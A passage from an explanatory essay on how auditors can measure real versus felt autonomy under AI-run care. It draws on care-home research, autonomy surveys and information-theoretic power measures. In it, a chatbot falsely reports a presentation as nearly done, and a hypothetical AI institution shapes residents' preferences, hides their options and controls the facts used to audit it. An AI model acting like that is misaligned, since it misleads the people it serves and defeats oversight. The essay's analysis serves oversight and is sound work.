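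An auditor could not have used how well residents were doing a year later to rank these homes by how much freedom they allowed. Felt autonomy would have been a better guide, but at the start of the study it correlated 0.51 with adjustment, slightly more than with the home's freedom. A high felt-autonomy score was therefore at least as good a sign that a resident was contented as that they were free.

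Other research in care homes finds that people who feel autonomous tend to feel well. Bradshaw, Anderson and Banday (2023) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' autonomy and their wellness, and of −0.16 between being controlled and wellness. *Longitudinal associations of autonomy, relatedness and competence* found that, among 128 frail residents of four Dutch homes, satisfaction of the need for autonomy predicted life satisfaction and depressive feelings five to eight months later. These findings are good reasons for a home to care about felt autonomy, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether residents who feel free actually are.

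Privacy, family contact and a sense of security seem to matter more to residents' satisfaction than control over their time. *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms* compared residents of selected homes in Poland and Slovakia. In the Polish group, life satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with residents' influence over how their day was organised, against 0.43 with privacy, 0.42 with regular family contact and 0.39 with a sense of security. The Slovak answers followed a different pattern, but the Polish figures suggest that a home could keep people fairly satisfied by providing privacy, visits and safety while deciding most of the day for them.

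By the second visit a year later, 43 of the original 126 residents had died, could not be found or refused to continue. Their average life satisfaction at the start had been 4.38 out of 7, compared with 5.08 for those who stayed in the study. The average for the whole group was therefore about 4.84, so a second survey of only those who stayed would have shown a rise of about a quarter of a point even if nobody's satisfaction had changed. An auditor should compare people only with their own earlier answers and find out what happened to everyone who is missing.

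Philippe and Vallerand found that the number of years a resident had spent in the home was unrelated to any of the main measures, including felt autonomy. This is reassuring because, if people slowly got used to restrictions and came to feel free under them, long-standing residents might have reported more autonomy than newcomers. But people may adapt within a few weeks of moving in, and a study that starts later would not detect that.

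### Residents who did better with less freedom

Fourteen years earlier, O'Connor and Vallerand (1994), in *The Relative Effects of Actual and Experienced Autonomy on Motivation*, studied 129 residents, also from 11 homes. They found that both actual opportunities for autonomy and felt autonomy were related to residents' motivation, and that the opportunities had their effect through how residents perceived them. They called this "suggestive support" for the causal chain. The later study also found that perception was important, but it found no overall relationship between how much freedom a home gave its residents and how motivated they were.

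A second 1994 paper by O'Connor and Vallerand may help explain why. They found that residents with self-determined motivation were better adjusted in homes that offered more choice, while residents with less self-determined motivation were better adjusted in homes that constrained them more.

If freedom helps some residents and harms others, an average can hide both effects. Suppose a strict home relaxes its rules, and half its residents gain five points on a scale of adjustment while the other half lose five. The average doesn't change, even though every resident was affected.

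Residents might do better under constraint for different reasons. Some people who are tired or ill may find decisions a burden and be glad to have fewer. But a strict home could also have taught residents to stop wanting to decide, and those who had learned this would be more comfortable than those who still minded. Their good adjustment would then be a result of adaptive preferences. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what residents were like before they moved in, or to change how much choice they had, as the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin did in an experiment in the 1970s.

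It would be a mistake to require everyone to make the same number of decisions, because that would push some people to decide things they would rather leave to others. But it would be a worse mistake to let the caring institution sort people by how much freedom suits them. The institution could make someone passive, put her under the strictest regime, and then cite how well she had adjusted as proof that she belonged there.

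A uniform standard seems safer if it applies to what people can do. Everyone could have the right to choose, to get help with choosing, and to hand a decision to someone else and take it back later. Ruth could leave her whole week to the institution, and Owen could plan his own. The 1994 finding doesn't test this arrangement, because a home taking away a choice is different from a resident asking the home to choose. Some residents might find even being offered a choice tiring, and an auditor would have to watch for that.

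### Residents and observers watching the same care

Video can show what happened to one person on one occasion, whereas a head nurse's account describes a home in general. *Need fulfillment in the nursing home* (Custers, Westerhof and colleagues, 2013) used video to compare residents' views with those of outsiders. The 36 participants were physically frail, with an average age of 80. Each rated how well their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were met in general, in their relationship with a caregiver, and during one episode of care that the researchers had filmed. Trained observers with no connection to the home watched the recording and rated the same episode.

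Residents gave higher ratings than the observers did, and agreement between the two was weak to moderate. The study's 36 people were too few to estimate that agreement precisely. For example, an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.57.

Only the residents' ratings of their lives in general were related to their wellbeing, which was also self-reported. Like the observers' ratings, residents' own ratings of the filmed episode were unrelated to their wellbeing, so the result doesn't show that the observers missed what mattered. A single episode may be too small a part of someone's life to affect their wellbeing much. Residents who tend to describe their lives favourably could also have given both higher general ratings and higher wellbeing scores.

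Two years earlier, Custers, Kuin and colleagues (2011), in *Need support and wellbeing during morning care activities*, filmed residents of four Dutch homes three times each, with different caregivers. Residents' needs were moderately well met on average, and those who got more support for them were doing better during care. The researchers could not tell whether this support improved residents' wellbeing more generally. More educated caregivers gave more support, so a resident's autonomy may depend on who is on duty. A resident quoted in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, the published version of the review by Bradshaw and colleagues, says that being able to rely on staff willingly "depends on how the nurses are". An interview with the head nurse would probably not reveal such differences.

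When a resident and an observer disagree, either could be right. An observer who sees a caregiver pick out a blue cardigan without asking may record a missed choice, not knowing that the resident told the caregiver months ago to always bring the blue one. But the resident may instead have stopped expecting anyone to ask. Custers and colleagues offer possible explanations for residents' higher ratings, including mental coping strategies, changes in how people see themselves, and the power that staff have over them. They call the result a paradox, because care should centre on what residents need, but this is hard to establish if residents have adapted their needs to the care.

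Observation is even more important for people like the retired teacher with dementia. *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* (Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,815 structured observations of 55 residents on eight Dutch wards as they got up, washed, dressed and had breakfast. Staff gave only limited support for choice, and some took over tasks without considering what the individual resident could still decide. If staff assume that the teacher cannot choose, she will have few chances to show that she can, and the home's records will seem to confirm the assumption.

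In *Interrater Agreement Between Resident‐Self Assessments and Proxy Rated Assessments*, Silvennoinen, Johansson and colleagues recommend considering the views of residents, relatives and staff together, particularly when residents have trouble expressing their own. The teacher's daughter might notice that her mother is eating porridge every morning after a lifetime of refusing it. But she might also value her mother's safety more than her mother's freedom, so her opinion should not simply replace her mother's.

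### Daily chatbot users

People who use AI every day also report feeling more in control of their lives, and for them there is much less outside evidence. The 51 users in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* described gains that the researchers sorted into five dimensions of agency:

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
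| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Identifying a broken door part from a photo |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Organising one's thoughts by discussing philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage feelings | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Preparing for an interview with a personality profile of the interviewer |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and influence them | Learning what to ask clinicians about support for a son with autism |

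Most people reported gains in more than one dimension, but structural gains were the least common. Many felt more capable in their own lives but expected no say in how AI would affect society. One German participant said, "I can't stop it." Structural agency is the closest of the five dimensions to alternatives and security, so an auditor who averaged the dimensions could miss a weakness where those conditions are most at risk.

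The researchers collected their evidence between April and June 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. In each country, four of them did a further hour with a friend or relative present, so that the researchers could compare the two accounts. This was the study's main outside check, and it covered only 12 people. The study recruited only daily chatbot users as main participants, so it would have missed people who had felt weakened by AI and given it up. The care-home study lost its less satisfied residents in a similar way.

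This design is good at showing what people feel and how they explain it, but it cannot show how common the feelings are or whether AI caused the changes people described. Some of those changes, if they happened as described, were real gains in agency. Angela, a pseudonymous American user, credited a chatbot with helping her reverse her prediabetes, leave a partner and get an abusive manager fired. An auditor could check her medical record and the firing, but it would be harder to tell whether the same things would have happened without the chatbot.

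Other gains would be nearly impossible to check. Rhonda, who runs a small business, felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Yet her chatbot had repeatedly told her that an investor presentation was almost finished and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. This may have been sensible, because she also credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult. But if such a failure hardly affects how capable people feel, felt agency is a poor guide to how well the AI is working for them.

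Some users suspected that they were getting less capable. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. To test for this, a researcher could give people the same tasks with and without AI, then repeat the test a year later. The results would show whether anyone had become more capable with AI but less capable without it.

It isn't obvious which result should count as actual agency. Losing a skill to a reliable tool may not matter, as Buijsman and colleagues argue. If Travis can count on having the AI and can switch providers, what he can do with it seems the better measure. If an institution that cares for him could take the AI away, what he can do without it matters too, because he would have to rely on that in a dispute with the institution.

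People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains in felt agency, while some who were secure and confident reported none. Isaac, a young man in Singapore, had felt in control of his life since childhood and did not think AI had changed that. Lila, an American who doubted her own abilities, kept redrafting emails with a chatbot because she believed anything it wrote would be better than her own work. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* suggests that people like her are more likely to defer to AI, even when they feel more capable overall. A caring institution that took in people at their lowest could truthfully report large gains in felt agency, so an auditor should look at how much control people actually have now, as well as how much more they feel they have.

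### Older people and automated care

Huang's experiment with older people in China comes closer to comparing perceived autonomy with actual autonomy, because the two descriptions fixed what each care system did. Perceived autonomy differed by 0.40 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, between the two groups of readers. A randomly chosen reader of the description of the less controlling system would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other description about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the systems had not differed. Averaging a few hundred answers can therefore reveal a difference in control that a single answer usually would not. These readers were also told what the system did, whereas Ruth would have to work out what the institution was doing.

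The survey that followed covered 298 people who had used such services or come into contact with them. Huang asked them how much the system seemed to rely on automated judgment and compared their answers with how autonomous they felt. The survey had no outside measure of control. People who thought the system relied more on automated judgment felt less autonomous (a standardised coefficient of −0.36). Feeling that the system was taking over their decisions and feeling watched by it explained most of this association. After adjusting for both feelings, Huang found a remaining coefficient of −0.09, which could be due to chance. In the experiment, the two feelings were almost unrelated, so an auditor should ask about both.

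The more people thought the system did, the more they felt it was taking over, and this feeling rose more than twice as steeply among people with low digital literacy as among those with high literacy (0.56 against 0.24). On average, however, people with high literacy did not feel less replaced than others. Literacy also made no clear difference to the feeling of being watched. Huang suggests that people who understand the system can treat its output as advice rather than as a decision. Usage logs could show whether these people overrule the system more often, which would mean they have more actual autonomy, or follow it just as often and feel better about doing so.

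### Reading the gap

An auditor who has both kinds of score for the same person can look at the difference between them. Because the scales have different units, she first has to convert each score to z, the number of standard deviations above or below average:

gap = z(felt autonomy) − z(actual autonomy)

Suppose an observer had rated Ruth and Owen individually on the nine-point scale from the nursing home study. Ruth averages 7 for felt autonomy, and the observer gives her 4. Owen gets 5.5 for both. If we standardize the scores using that study's means and standard deviations and subtract observed from felt autonomy, Ruth's gap is 0.75 − (−1.08), or about 1.8, and Owen's is −0.72 − 0.29, or about −1.0. By this measure, Ruth feels much freer than her circumstances would suggest, and Owen feels less free than his would suggest.

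A difference between two scores is usually less reliable than the scores themselves, because it contains the errors of both. If the two scales have equal variance, the reliability of the gap is

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation) = (0.835 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.69.

That is just below the conventional threshold of 0.70, and it is a generous estimate because it uses the psychologists' agreement about the notes as a measure of how reliable the facts are. The gap is therefore enough reason to visit someone, but not enough to judge their care.

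The choice of comparison group matters more. The gaps must average zero within any group that supplies the averages, so if a caring institution had made everyone feel freer by the same amount, the gaps would not show it. To detect this, the averages would have to come from people living outside the institution, or from measurements taken before it took over people's care.

An auditor would expect a large positive gap like Ruth's in managed contentment. She may feel free because nobody has refused her anything, because she has lowered her expectations, or because she doesn't want to seem ungrateful. But the monk might have the same gap, because an observer would see him obeying orders all day but not the decision he made at 25. The observer may also have missed an informal arrangement, like the one about the blue cardigan. The auditor should therefore ask who first decided on the arrangement,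 whether the person knew what they were agreeing to, and what happened the last time they asked for something different.

A negative gap like Owen's has other possible causes. Some nominal options can't be used, like the cars of the women in Delhi who had never learned to drive. A resident may not know that she can eat at another time, or she may know that the cook will sigh if she does. Observers can easily miss such pressure, so an auditor should not assume that the person is mistaken. Depression can make real choices feel worthless, in which case the remedy is treatment. Someone may also feel less free because he has begun to want more from life, and an institution would harm him if it tried to close the gap by lowering his hopes again.

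A match between the scores for felt and actual autonomy is reassuring only if the scores have separate sources. In the 11 homes, the psychologists never had to rely on residents, but they did rely on the head nurses. If the institution caring for Ruth shaped how free she felt and also supplied the facts about what she could do, both scores might be high and both might be wrong. An observer would need to get some of the facts herself, for instance by asking for lunch at three o'clock or helping a resident apply to move out.

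## Surveys of who decides and among what options

It would take an observer years to test every home in a city by asking for lunch at three o'clock. A survey is quicker, and its questions need not be about feelings. The auditor could ask Ruth who decides how she spends her week, how much her own view counts, and what else she could do with her time.

The case for asking such questions comes from the capability approach, a way of judging welfare that Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum share. The encyclopedia entry *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised. Two women may both spend every winter at home, one because she likes it there and the other because she has no way to travel. They have the same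 functioning and may be equally content, but only the first could have gone away. The capability approach judges their lives by what each can do and be, not only by what she does or feels. It also doesn't judge by resources alone, because people differ in what they can do with them. For example, a free rail pass is little use to a woman who can't get onto the train.

### Three components of autonomy

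In the late 2000s the British government was building a framework for monitoring inequality, based partly on the capability approach. It could already measure what people achieved and whether others treated them fairly, but it had no good measure of autonomy, so the Government Equalities Office paid for research to develop one. *Measuring Inequality* (Burchardt, Evans and Holder, 2010) defined autonomy as the amount of choice, control and empowerment people have over their lives, and divided it into three components.

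| Component | What a person needs | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | To have thought about their own values and goals | Conditioned expectations, which past experience has narrowed |
| Active or delegated decision-making | To decide, to share in deciding, or to hand the decision over freely | Passivity, or coercion by someone more powerful |
| A wide range of good options | To have good alternatives and know about them | Structural constraints such as poverty, and a lack of information, advice or support |

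Conditioned expectations are another name for adaptive preferences. People can have only one or two of the three components of autonomy, but they need all three for complete autonomy.

Burchardt and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who has no paid job. If she has thought about it, wants time for her art and has someone to support her, she is unemployed by choice. In a second version, paid work has never occurred to her because she absorbed the idea that women like her don't do it. In a third, she wants a job but her partner forbids it. In the last, nobody stops her but she can't find suitable work. Employment statistics would count her the same way in all four cases, but she is autonomous only in the first.

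The components roughly match three of the four conditions for a self-directed life: endorsement, decision and alternatives. The fourth, security, is largely missing, although Burchardt and colleagues partly cover it when they discuss delegation. They draw on the independent living movement, in which disabled people have campaigned for control over their own support. Some disabled people in Britain receive money to arrange that support, and a relative may manage the budget for them, but the disabled person keeps the right to take part in decisions and to take back control.

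### The sequence of questions

The main product of the research was a set of five questions that an interviewer can ask about almost any area of life:

1. How good is the situation? The seven answers run from "so good it could not be better" to "so bad, it could not be worse".
2. Who normally makes the decisions? It may be the respondent, a partner, a relative or friend, a professional such as a carer, or some of these together.
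3. If the respondent doesn't decide alone, how often do their views have equal weight in important decisions?
4. How important would it be to see an improvement?
5. What prevents an improvement? Respondents agree or disagree with a list of reasons, including shortage of money, lack of advice, pressure from others and low self-confidence.

A satisfaction survey would stop after the first question. The later ones let an auditor compare how people evaluate their situation with more factual answers about who decides. Some combinations suggest a particular problem:

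| Pattern of answers | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Others take part in the decisions, and the respondent's views lack equal weight | Coercion |
| The situation is not good, and the respondent wants it to improve | Structural constraint |
| The situation is not good, but improvement is unimportant | Conditioned expectations |
| The respondent's views lack equal weight, but the situation is good or improvement is unimportant | Conditioned expectations |

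If a woman answers that her husband decides about large purchases and her opinion rarely counts, but that the situation is very good and needs no improvement, her answers fit the last pattern. She may be content only because she no longer expects to have a say. But Burchardt and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has willingly delegated these decisions can give the same answers, and that an analyst would need more information to know whether she had thought about the arrangement.

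### What people understood by "choice and control"

The researchers tested their questions in 34 interviews, in which people answered the questions and then explained how they had understood them. Self-reflection was the hardest component to measure. Nearly everyone agreed with the statement "My life is based on what I think is important to me", so it could not distinguish people who had examined their lives from people who hadn't.

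Talking with respondents sometimes revealed what their survey answers alone would have hidden. One man had lived on benefits for years and had about £50 a week before bills, which he called perfectly adequate. He answered that shortage of money "sometimes" kept him from doing things that mattered to him, while people with far more money answered "often" or "always or nearly always". But he wanted to go to social events more often. He said he preferred volunteering to the pressures of a paid job, but the interviewers thought a lack of confidence was also holding him back. Burchardt and Holder (2012) conclude in *Developing Survey Measures of Inequality of Autonomy in the UK* that such lowered expectations could be detected only indirectly.

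The interviewers also asked people to place themselves on a ladder with ten steps, from no free choice and control over their lives to the most. People interpreted this in several ways:

- Some thought about law and government. One asked whether the question meant "if people can just do what they want".
- Some considered the whole course of their lives and others their daily routine. One self-employed man felt free because he could shed his responsibilities if he wished, while four other self-employed people felt obliged to accept whatever work came.
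- When the question was about family, some thought it meant controlling their relatives. Others chose step 5 for their household because they shared decisions equally with a partner or housemate.
- Some ignored money. A woman with very little put herself high on the ladder because, as she explained, "I control the buying if there is the money".

The last two interpretations would cause trouble in an audit. A 5 could mean that a resident and the institution make decisions as equals, or that the institution has taken over half of the resident's life. A 10 could come from a resident who makes every decision but has almost no options.

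Comparing one person's score with another's is also risky. A woman on incapacity benefits rated her control over her health at 6, because she knew what was wrong and what she had to do about it. A younger woman who trained for sports events nearly every day rated hers at only 8. Burchardt and colleagues suggest that changes in one person's score over time may be more informative than differences between people.

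They still recommend the phrase "choice and control" for broad surveys, and suggest that larger samples might offset some of the differences in interpretation. That would work if the differences were random, but not if everyone in a group shared the same misunderstanding, as the residents of one institution might.

Narrower questions were more informative. When interviewers asked about the household in general, people answered positively even if they went on to describe problems. They were more forthcoming when asked about major household expenses. One man felt he had much less control over his health and work-life balance than his overall score suggested. An auditor should therefore ask Ruth separately about her home, her money, her friends and how she spends her days.

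### The pilot survey

In 2009 the Office for National Statistics asked 1,071 people across Great Britain a revised set of questions. This pilot sampled only private households, so it did not test the questions on people in care homes, whose situation would have been closest to Ruth's.

The researchers wrote ten of the questions as general statements about life to represent the three components. They used factor analysis to see whether people's answers grouped in the same way. A loading further from zero means a statement is more closely connected to its group.

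| Group | Statements, in short | Loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Active or delegated decision-making | Free to decide how to live; free to plan for the future; life is full of opportunities | 0.57, 0.74, 0.56 |
| Coercion | Sometimes pushed around in life | −0.94 |
| Range and quality of options | Life has shaped itself without my choices; no point trying to improve it | 0.42, −0.70 |
| Self-reflection | Judge myself by what I think important; clear idea of how I want to live | 0.56, 0.34 |

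The researchers made scales from the first three groups by adding up the answers. They could not make one for self-reflection because the answers to its statements were not consistent enough with each other. This is a serious gap for an auditor, since self-reflection is where Ruth seems most likely to fall short.

The other scales are weaker than you would expect from their names. The coercion scale has only one statement. The statement about life being full of opportunities was meant to measure options but ended up on the decision-making scale, while the one about life shaping itself moved from decision-making to options. Both statements on the options scale describe having little choice, yet their loadings have opposite signs, which is odd unless the researchers reversed the scoring of one. All of these statements are about impressions of life as a whole, so they share the weaknesses of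 measures of felt autonomy. The five-question template seems more useful for an audit because its questions are about who decides on something in particular.

On these scales, people who felt unable to decide for themselves usually also felt pushed around, but feeling pushed around was unrelated to having poor options. A survey that measured only pressure would therefore miss people who have few good alternatives but feel no pressure.

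The pilot also compared 227 disabled people with 822 non-disabled people. The disabled respondents were more likely to feel left out of decisions and to see few good options, and slightly more likely to feel coerced. The sample was too small to estimate how common these problems were in Britain, but the differences were in the direction the researchers expected, which is some evidence that the scales work. *Public policy and inequalities of choice and autonomy* (2014) later supported this by finding that disabled people in the UK were more likely to have constrained autonomy in every respect it examined. Having few qualifications or belonging to a low socio-economic group was also a risk factor for constraints on several components of autonomy.

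The template picked out some people in each risk category. On major household expenses, the government's short summary, also called *Measuring Inequality* (2010), reports that 8.4% of respondents potentially lacked an active part in decisions, 32.1% lacked good options and 14.8% lacked self-reflection. The last figure is probably too high. It equals the sum of the figures for three groups in the full report (9%, 1.9% and 3.9%). The full report warns against adding its figures together because people may belong to more than one category.

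Many of those people may also have had reasonable expectations. The 9% were 96 people who were supposedly in a poor situation but didn't want to improve it. Yet among respondents who lived with others, 62 described their situation as bad or worse, and only about one of them thought improvement was unimportant. Many of the 96 must therefore have chosen a milder description, such as "alright", which people can reasonably consider good enough when it comes to household bills.

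Asking people how much control they had would have missed some people who had little say. Of the respondents flagged for possible coercion over household expenses, almost 40% reported little choice and control, but 23% reported a lot. An auditor would want to talk to that 23%, because their answers about particular decisions don't match how much control they reported overall.

### Delegation and passivity under AI care

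Suppose Ruth has a neighbour, Joan, who also leaves nearly everything to the caring institution. Joan asked it to plan her weeks four years ago because planning wore her out, but Ruth never asked it to plan hers. An interviewer asks both women the template's questions, with the institution added to the list of possible decision-makers. Both answer that their weeks are very good, that the institution normally decides how they spend them, and that improvement is unimportant.

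The question about equal weight doesn't separate them either. Both might answer "always" because the institution has never overruled them, and Burchardt and colleagues would then assume that both had delegated willingly. Or both might answer "rarely" because they take no part in the planning, and both would then fit the pattern for conditioned expectations. Either way, the template would be wrong about one of them.

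The final question might help, because its list of reasons includes "Having considered my options, this is the best situation possible". But interviewers ask it mainly of people who are dissatisfied or want an improvement, so Joan and Ruth would probably never hear it. An auditor looking for managed contentment should ask contented people a version of it too, and ask which options they considered.

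Other questions from the same research come closer to the difference between the two women. In reviewing earlier work, Burchardt and colleagues describe two further things to ask someone who doesn't make a decision: whether she could make it if she wanted to, and whether she would like to. Burchardt and Holder's interview questions also cover people's reasons for deciding as they do, much as the Relative Autonomy Index does, and one possible answer is that "there are no choices to make". An auditor could build on these questions and ask for details:

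| Question | Joan | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| How did this arrangement begin? | She asked for it four years ago | She can't remember anyone asking her |
| What else did you consider? | Planning her own weeks, or asking her sister to help | Nothing |
| Why do you leave these decisions to the institution? | She would rather spend the time painting | She didn't know there were decisions to make |
| How would you take them back? | By cancelling her instruction, as she did for a month last spring | She supposes she could ask |
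| What would you refuse to hand over? | Where she lives, and who has a key | She has never thought about it |

Joan can describe a decision, an alternative and how to take back control, as one would expect of informed delegation. Ruth's answers suggest passivity. Both women could truthfully have answered yes if asked only whether they could take back control, so interviewers need to ask how they would do it.

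Joan shouldn't score lower for making few decisions. Walker (2022) argues that when choice matters for symbolic reasons, such as recognising patients as equal and competent members of society, the important thing is having the opportunity to choose. A patient who understands the treatments may prefer to let his doctor pick one. An auditor should still ask Joan about each important area of her life, because knowingly delegating her weekly plans would not show that she had knowingly delegated her medical care or her savings.

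The pilot's questions about relationships suggest another way to ask about leaving. Respondents rated how often they would feel able to leave a relationship they were unhappy with. Among people who were married or living with a partner, 12.4% answered "rarely" or "never", compared with 4.5% of everyone else. People in happy relationships could answer too, by imagining that they had become unhappy. An auditor could ask the same question about the caring institution. Even though Ruth has never been unhappy there, she may know whether she would have anywhere else to go.

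Some of Ruth's answers could have innocent explanations. She may have agreed to the arrangement years ago and forgotten, or she may be worse than Joan at describing her reasons. Ruth might also learn from the interview that she could plan her own weeks. If she thought about it and kept the arrangement, she would be delegating knowingly from then on. The auditor would have to record her first answers as evidence about her care up to the interview, and return later to find out whether her new decision had lasted.

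### Options people do not know about

The greatest weakness of these surveys is that people may not know which options they lack, so their answers describe the options they can think of. Suppose Ruth answers that she has a good range of places to live. She could say this if the institution would move her to the coast and she knew it, if it would move her but had never mentioned it, or if it had ruled out the coast for everyone without telling them.

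Burchardt and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual options. They cite Bavetta and Peragine's argument that an option adds nothing to people's real freedom if they don't know about it when they decide. By that standard, keeping Ruth from knowing she could move to the coast takes away some of her freedom, even if a flat there is empty. But she can't report the loss, because she could hardly complain of a lack of advice about moving if it had never occurred to her to move.

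One remedy is to help people think before they answer. *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (2013), a British study in which people thought aloud as they answered questions about their capabilities, suggests that guiding people through identifying their capabilities may produce more consistent answers. An interviewer could show Ruth a list of ways that people her age live elsewhere, and ask which she could take up and how. But guidance can also steer people's answers. If the institution wrote the list, it could leave out whatever it didn't want to provide, and even an independent interviewer might make a life on the coast sound more attractive than it is.

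Burchardt and colleagues observe that the social influences on belief described in Marxist theories affect nearly everyone, so answers would vary too little for a survey to detect them. Surveying more people wouldn't solve this problem. Burchardt and colleagues reasonably set these theories aside in a study of inequality between groups in Britain, but an auditor of AI care can't do the same, because an institution could hide the same options from everyone in a city.

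As with felt autonomy, a researcher would need an outside comparison, which she might get by interviewing people who had recently arrived from elsewhere. She would also need an independent list of what residents can actually do, and a way to judge how much each option matters.

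## Mathematical measures of a person's power to reach goals

With a reliable list of what residents could actually do, the auditor could calculate how much choice each of them has without asking them anything. The simplest calculation is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three assumptions that are hard to object to at first sight:

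- People who have only one option are equally free, whatever that option is.
- Having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them.
- If two people gain the same new option, whoever had more freedom before still has more.

They showed that anyone who accepts all three must rank people's freedom by how many options they have, a principle they called naive. By that standard, Ruth would have more freedom choosing among forty breakfasts than among three towns to live in.

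Amartya Sen objected that freedom also depends on what a person thinks of the options, so adding worthless ones adds no freedom. He seems right about the breakfasts, but his objection creates a problem for an auditor of AI care. If options count only when Ruth values them, the result depends on her preferences, which the institution may have shaped.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of control that doesn't depend on preferences. It measures how reliably the actions of an animal, person or machine make a difference to what happens later. They first considered counting the available actions, much as players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves open. They didn't use this count because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

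Suppose Ruth has four call buttons. If each brings a different member of staff, anyone who sees who comes can tell which button she pressed. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities and two bits distinguish four, so the buttons give her 2 bits of control. If all four bring the same nurse, or each brings somebody at random, seeing who comes gives no information about which button she pressed, and she has 0 bits.

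Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a later situation could carry about a person's actions:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the person perceives at the end. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person could choose their actions, and information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from A to S. Because S includes only what the person perceives, a request adds nothing to Ruth's empowerment if she never notices any result.

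The formula for empowerment doesn't include goals, so it can be badly misleading. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one version, an AI assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other version, the assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person either reaches one of four goals at one of three steps or reaches none, which gives only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first version, in which the person can't reach any of their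 goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. The rankings produced by empowerment and a goal-based measure still agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026) introduced the goal-based measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, inspired by the capability approach. For every goal on a list, they ask how likely a person would be to attain it if they pursued it. Ruth has never wanted anything the institution had not predicted, so her history doesn't show whether she could attain such a goal, but a model can be used to estimate this.

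A goal is a state of affairs that someone might want, such as Ruth living on the coast. Her capability for a goal, C, is 1 if she has already attained it and 0 if things have come to an end without her attaining it. Otherwise, the AI calculates it one step at a time:

C = γ × (expected C at the next step)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for less if it takes longer to reach. With γ = 0.99, a goal that Owen is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. Without discounting, C is the probability of reaching the goal.

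Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log2 (sum of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much more a reliable route to a goal counts than an unreliable one. The result, I, is in bits, and 2^I is roughly the number of goals the person can effectively attain.

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms, requirements they think any reasonable measure should meet. They also give axioms for combining the results into a single objective for an AI.

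| Axioms | Purpose | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| C1–C6 | Measure how attainable one goal is | Depend only on the probabilities of what would happen; give 0 to an unreachable goal and 1 to an attained one; allow calculation step by step |
| I1–I7 | Combine goals into one person's power | Treat all goals alike; ignore unreachable ones; favour reliability; add up across unconnected parts of life |
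| P0–P8 | Combine the power of different people | Treat people alike; favour those with less power |
| T1–T8 | Combine power at different times | Give earlier power more weight |
| L1–L5 | Combine uncertain futures | Depend only on how likely each future is |

The axiom about reliability requires ζ to be greater than 1, and the axiom about unconnected parts of life leads to the logarithm. Several formulas for C would satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham use the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

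Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 mainly for its symmetry. If there are eight possible outcomes, each of them a goal, a person who can bring about whichever one they like has 3 bits of power. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If chance alone picks the outcome, each goal has a probability of 1/8, and Heitzig and Potham think the score should be as far below zero as full control is above it. With ζ = 2, the score is log2(8 × 1/64) = −3. (In their full theory, some goal on the list is always already attained, so the score can't fall below zero.) They also point out that ζ = 2 simplifies the relationship with empowerment. Both arguments are about mathematical neatness and don't show that 2 reflects how much reliability matters to people.

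### Ruth and Owen in bits

Suppose the list has eight goals, including keeping one's present routine, moving to the coast and starting a business. Owen would be certain to attain any of them if he tried. Ruth is certain to keep her routine, but would have only a 20% chance of attaining each of the other seven. Without discounting, and with ζ = 2:

Owen: log2(8 × 1²) = 3 bits

Ruth: log2(1² + 7 × 0.2²) = log2(1.28) ≈ 0.36 bits

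Owen can effectively attain eight goals and Ruth 1.28. If Ruth is happy with her routine and never tries anything else, both can still truthfully rate their lives 9 out of 10.

How far apart they are depends heavily on ζ. The axioms exclude a value of exactly 1, but it is useful for comparison:

| ζ | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 2 | 3 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 0.08 bits |

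Owen ranks higher each time, but other rankings can reverse as ζ changes. If ζ is 2, someone with a 60% chance of reaching each of eight goals has more power than someone certain to reach two goals. If ζ is 3, the first person has less. An auditor should therefore try several values of ζ before reporting that one person has more power than another.

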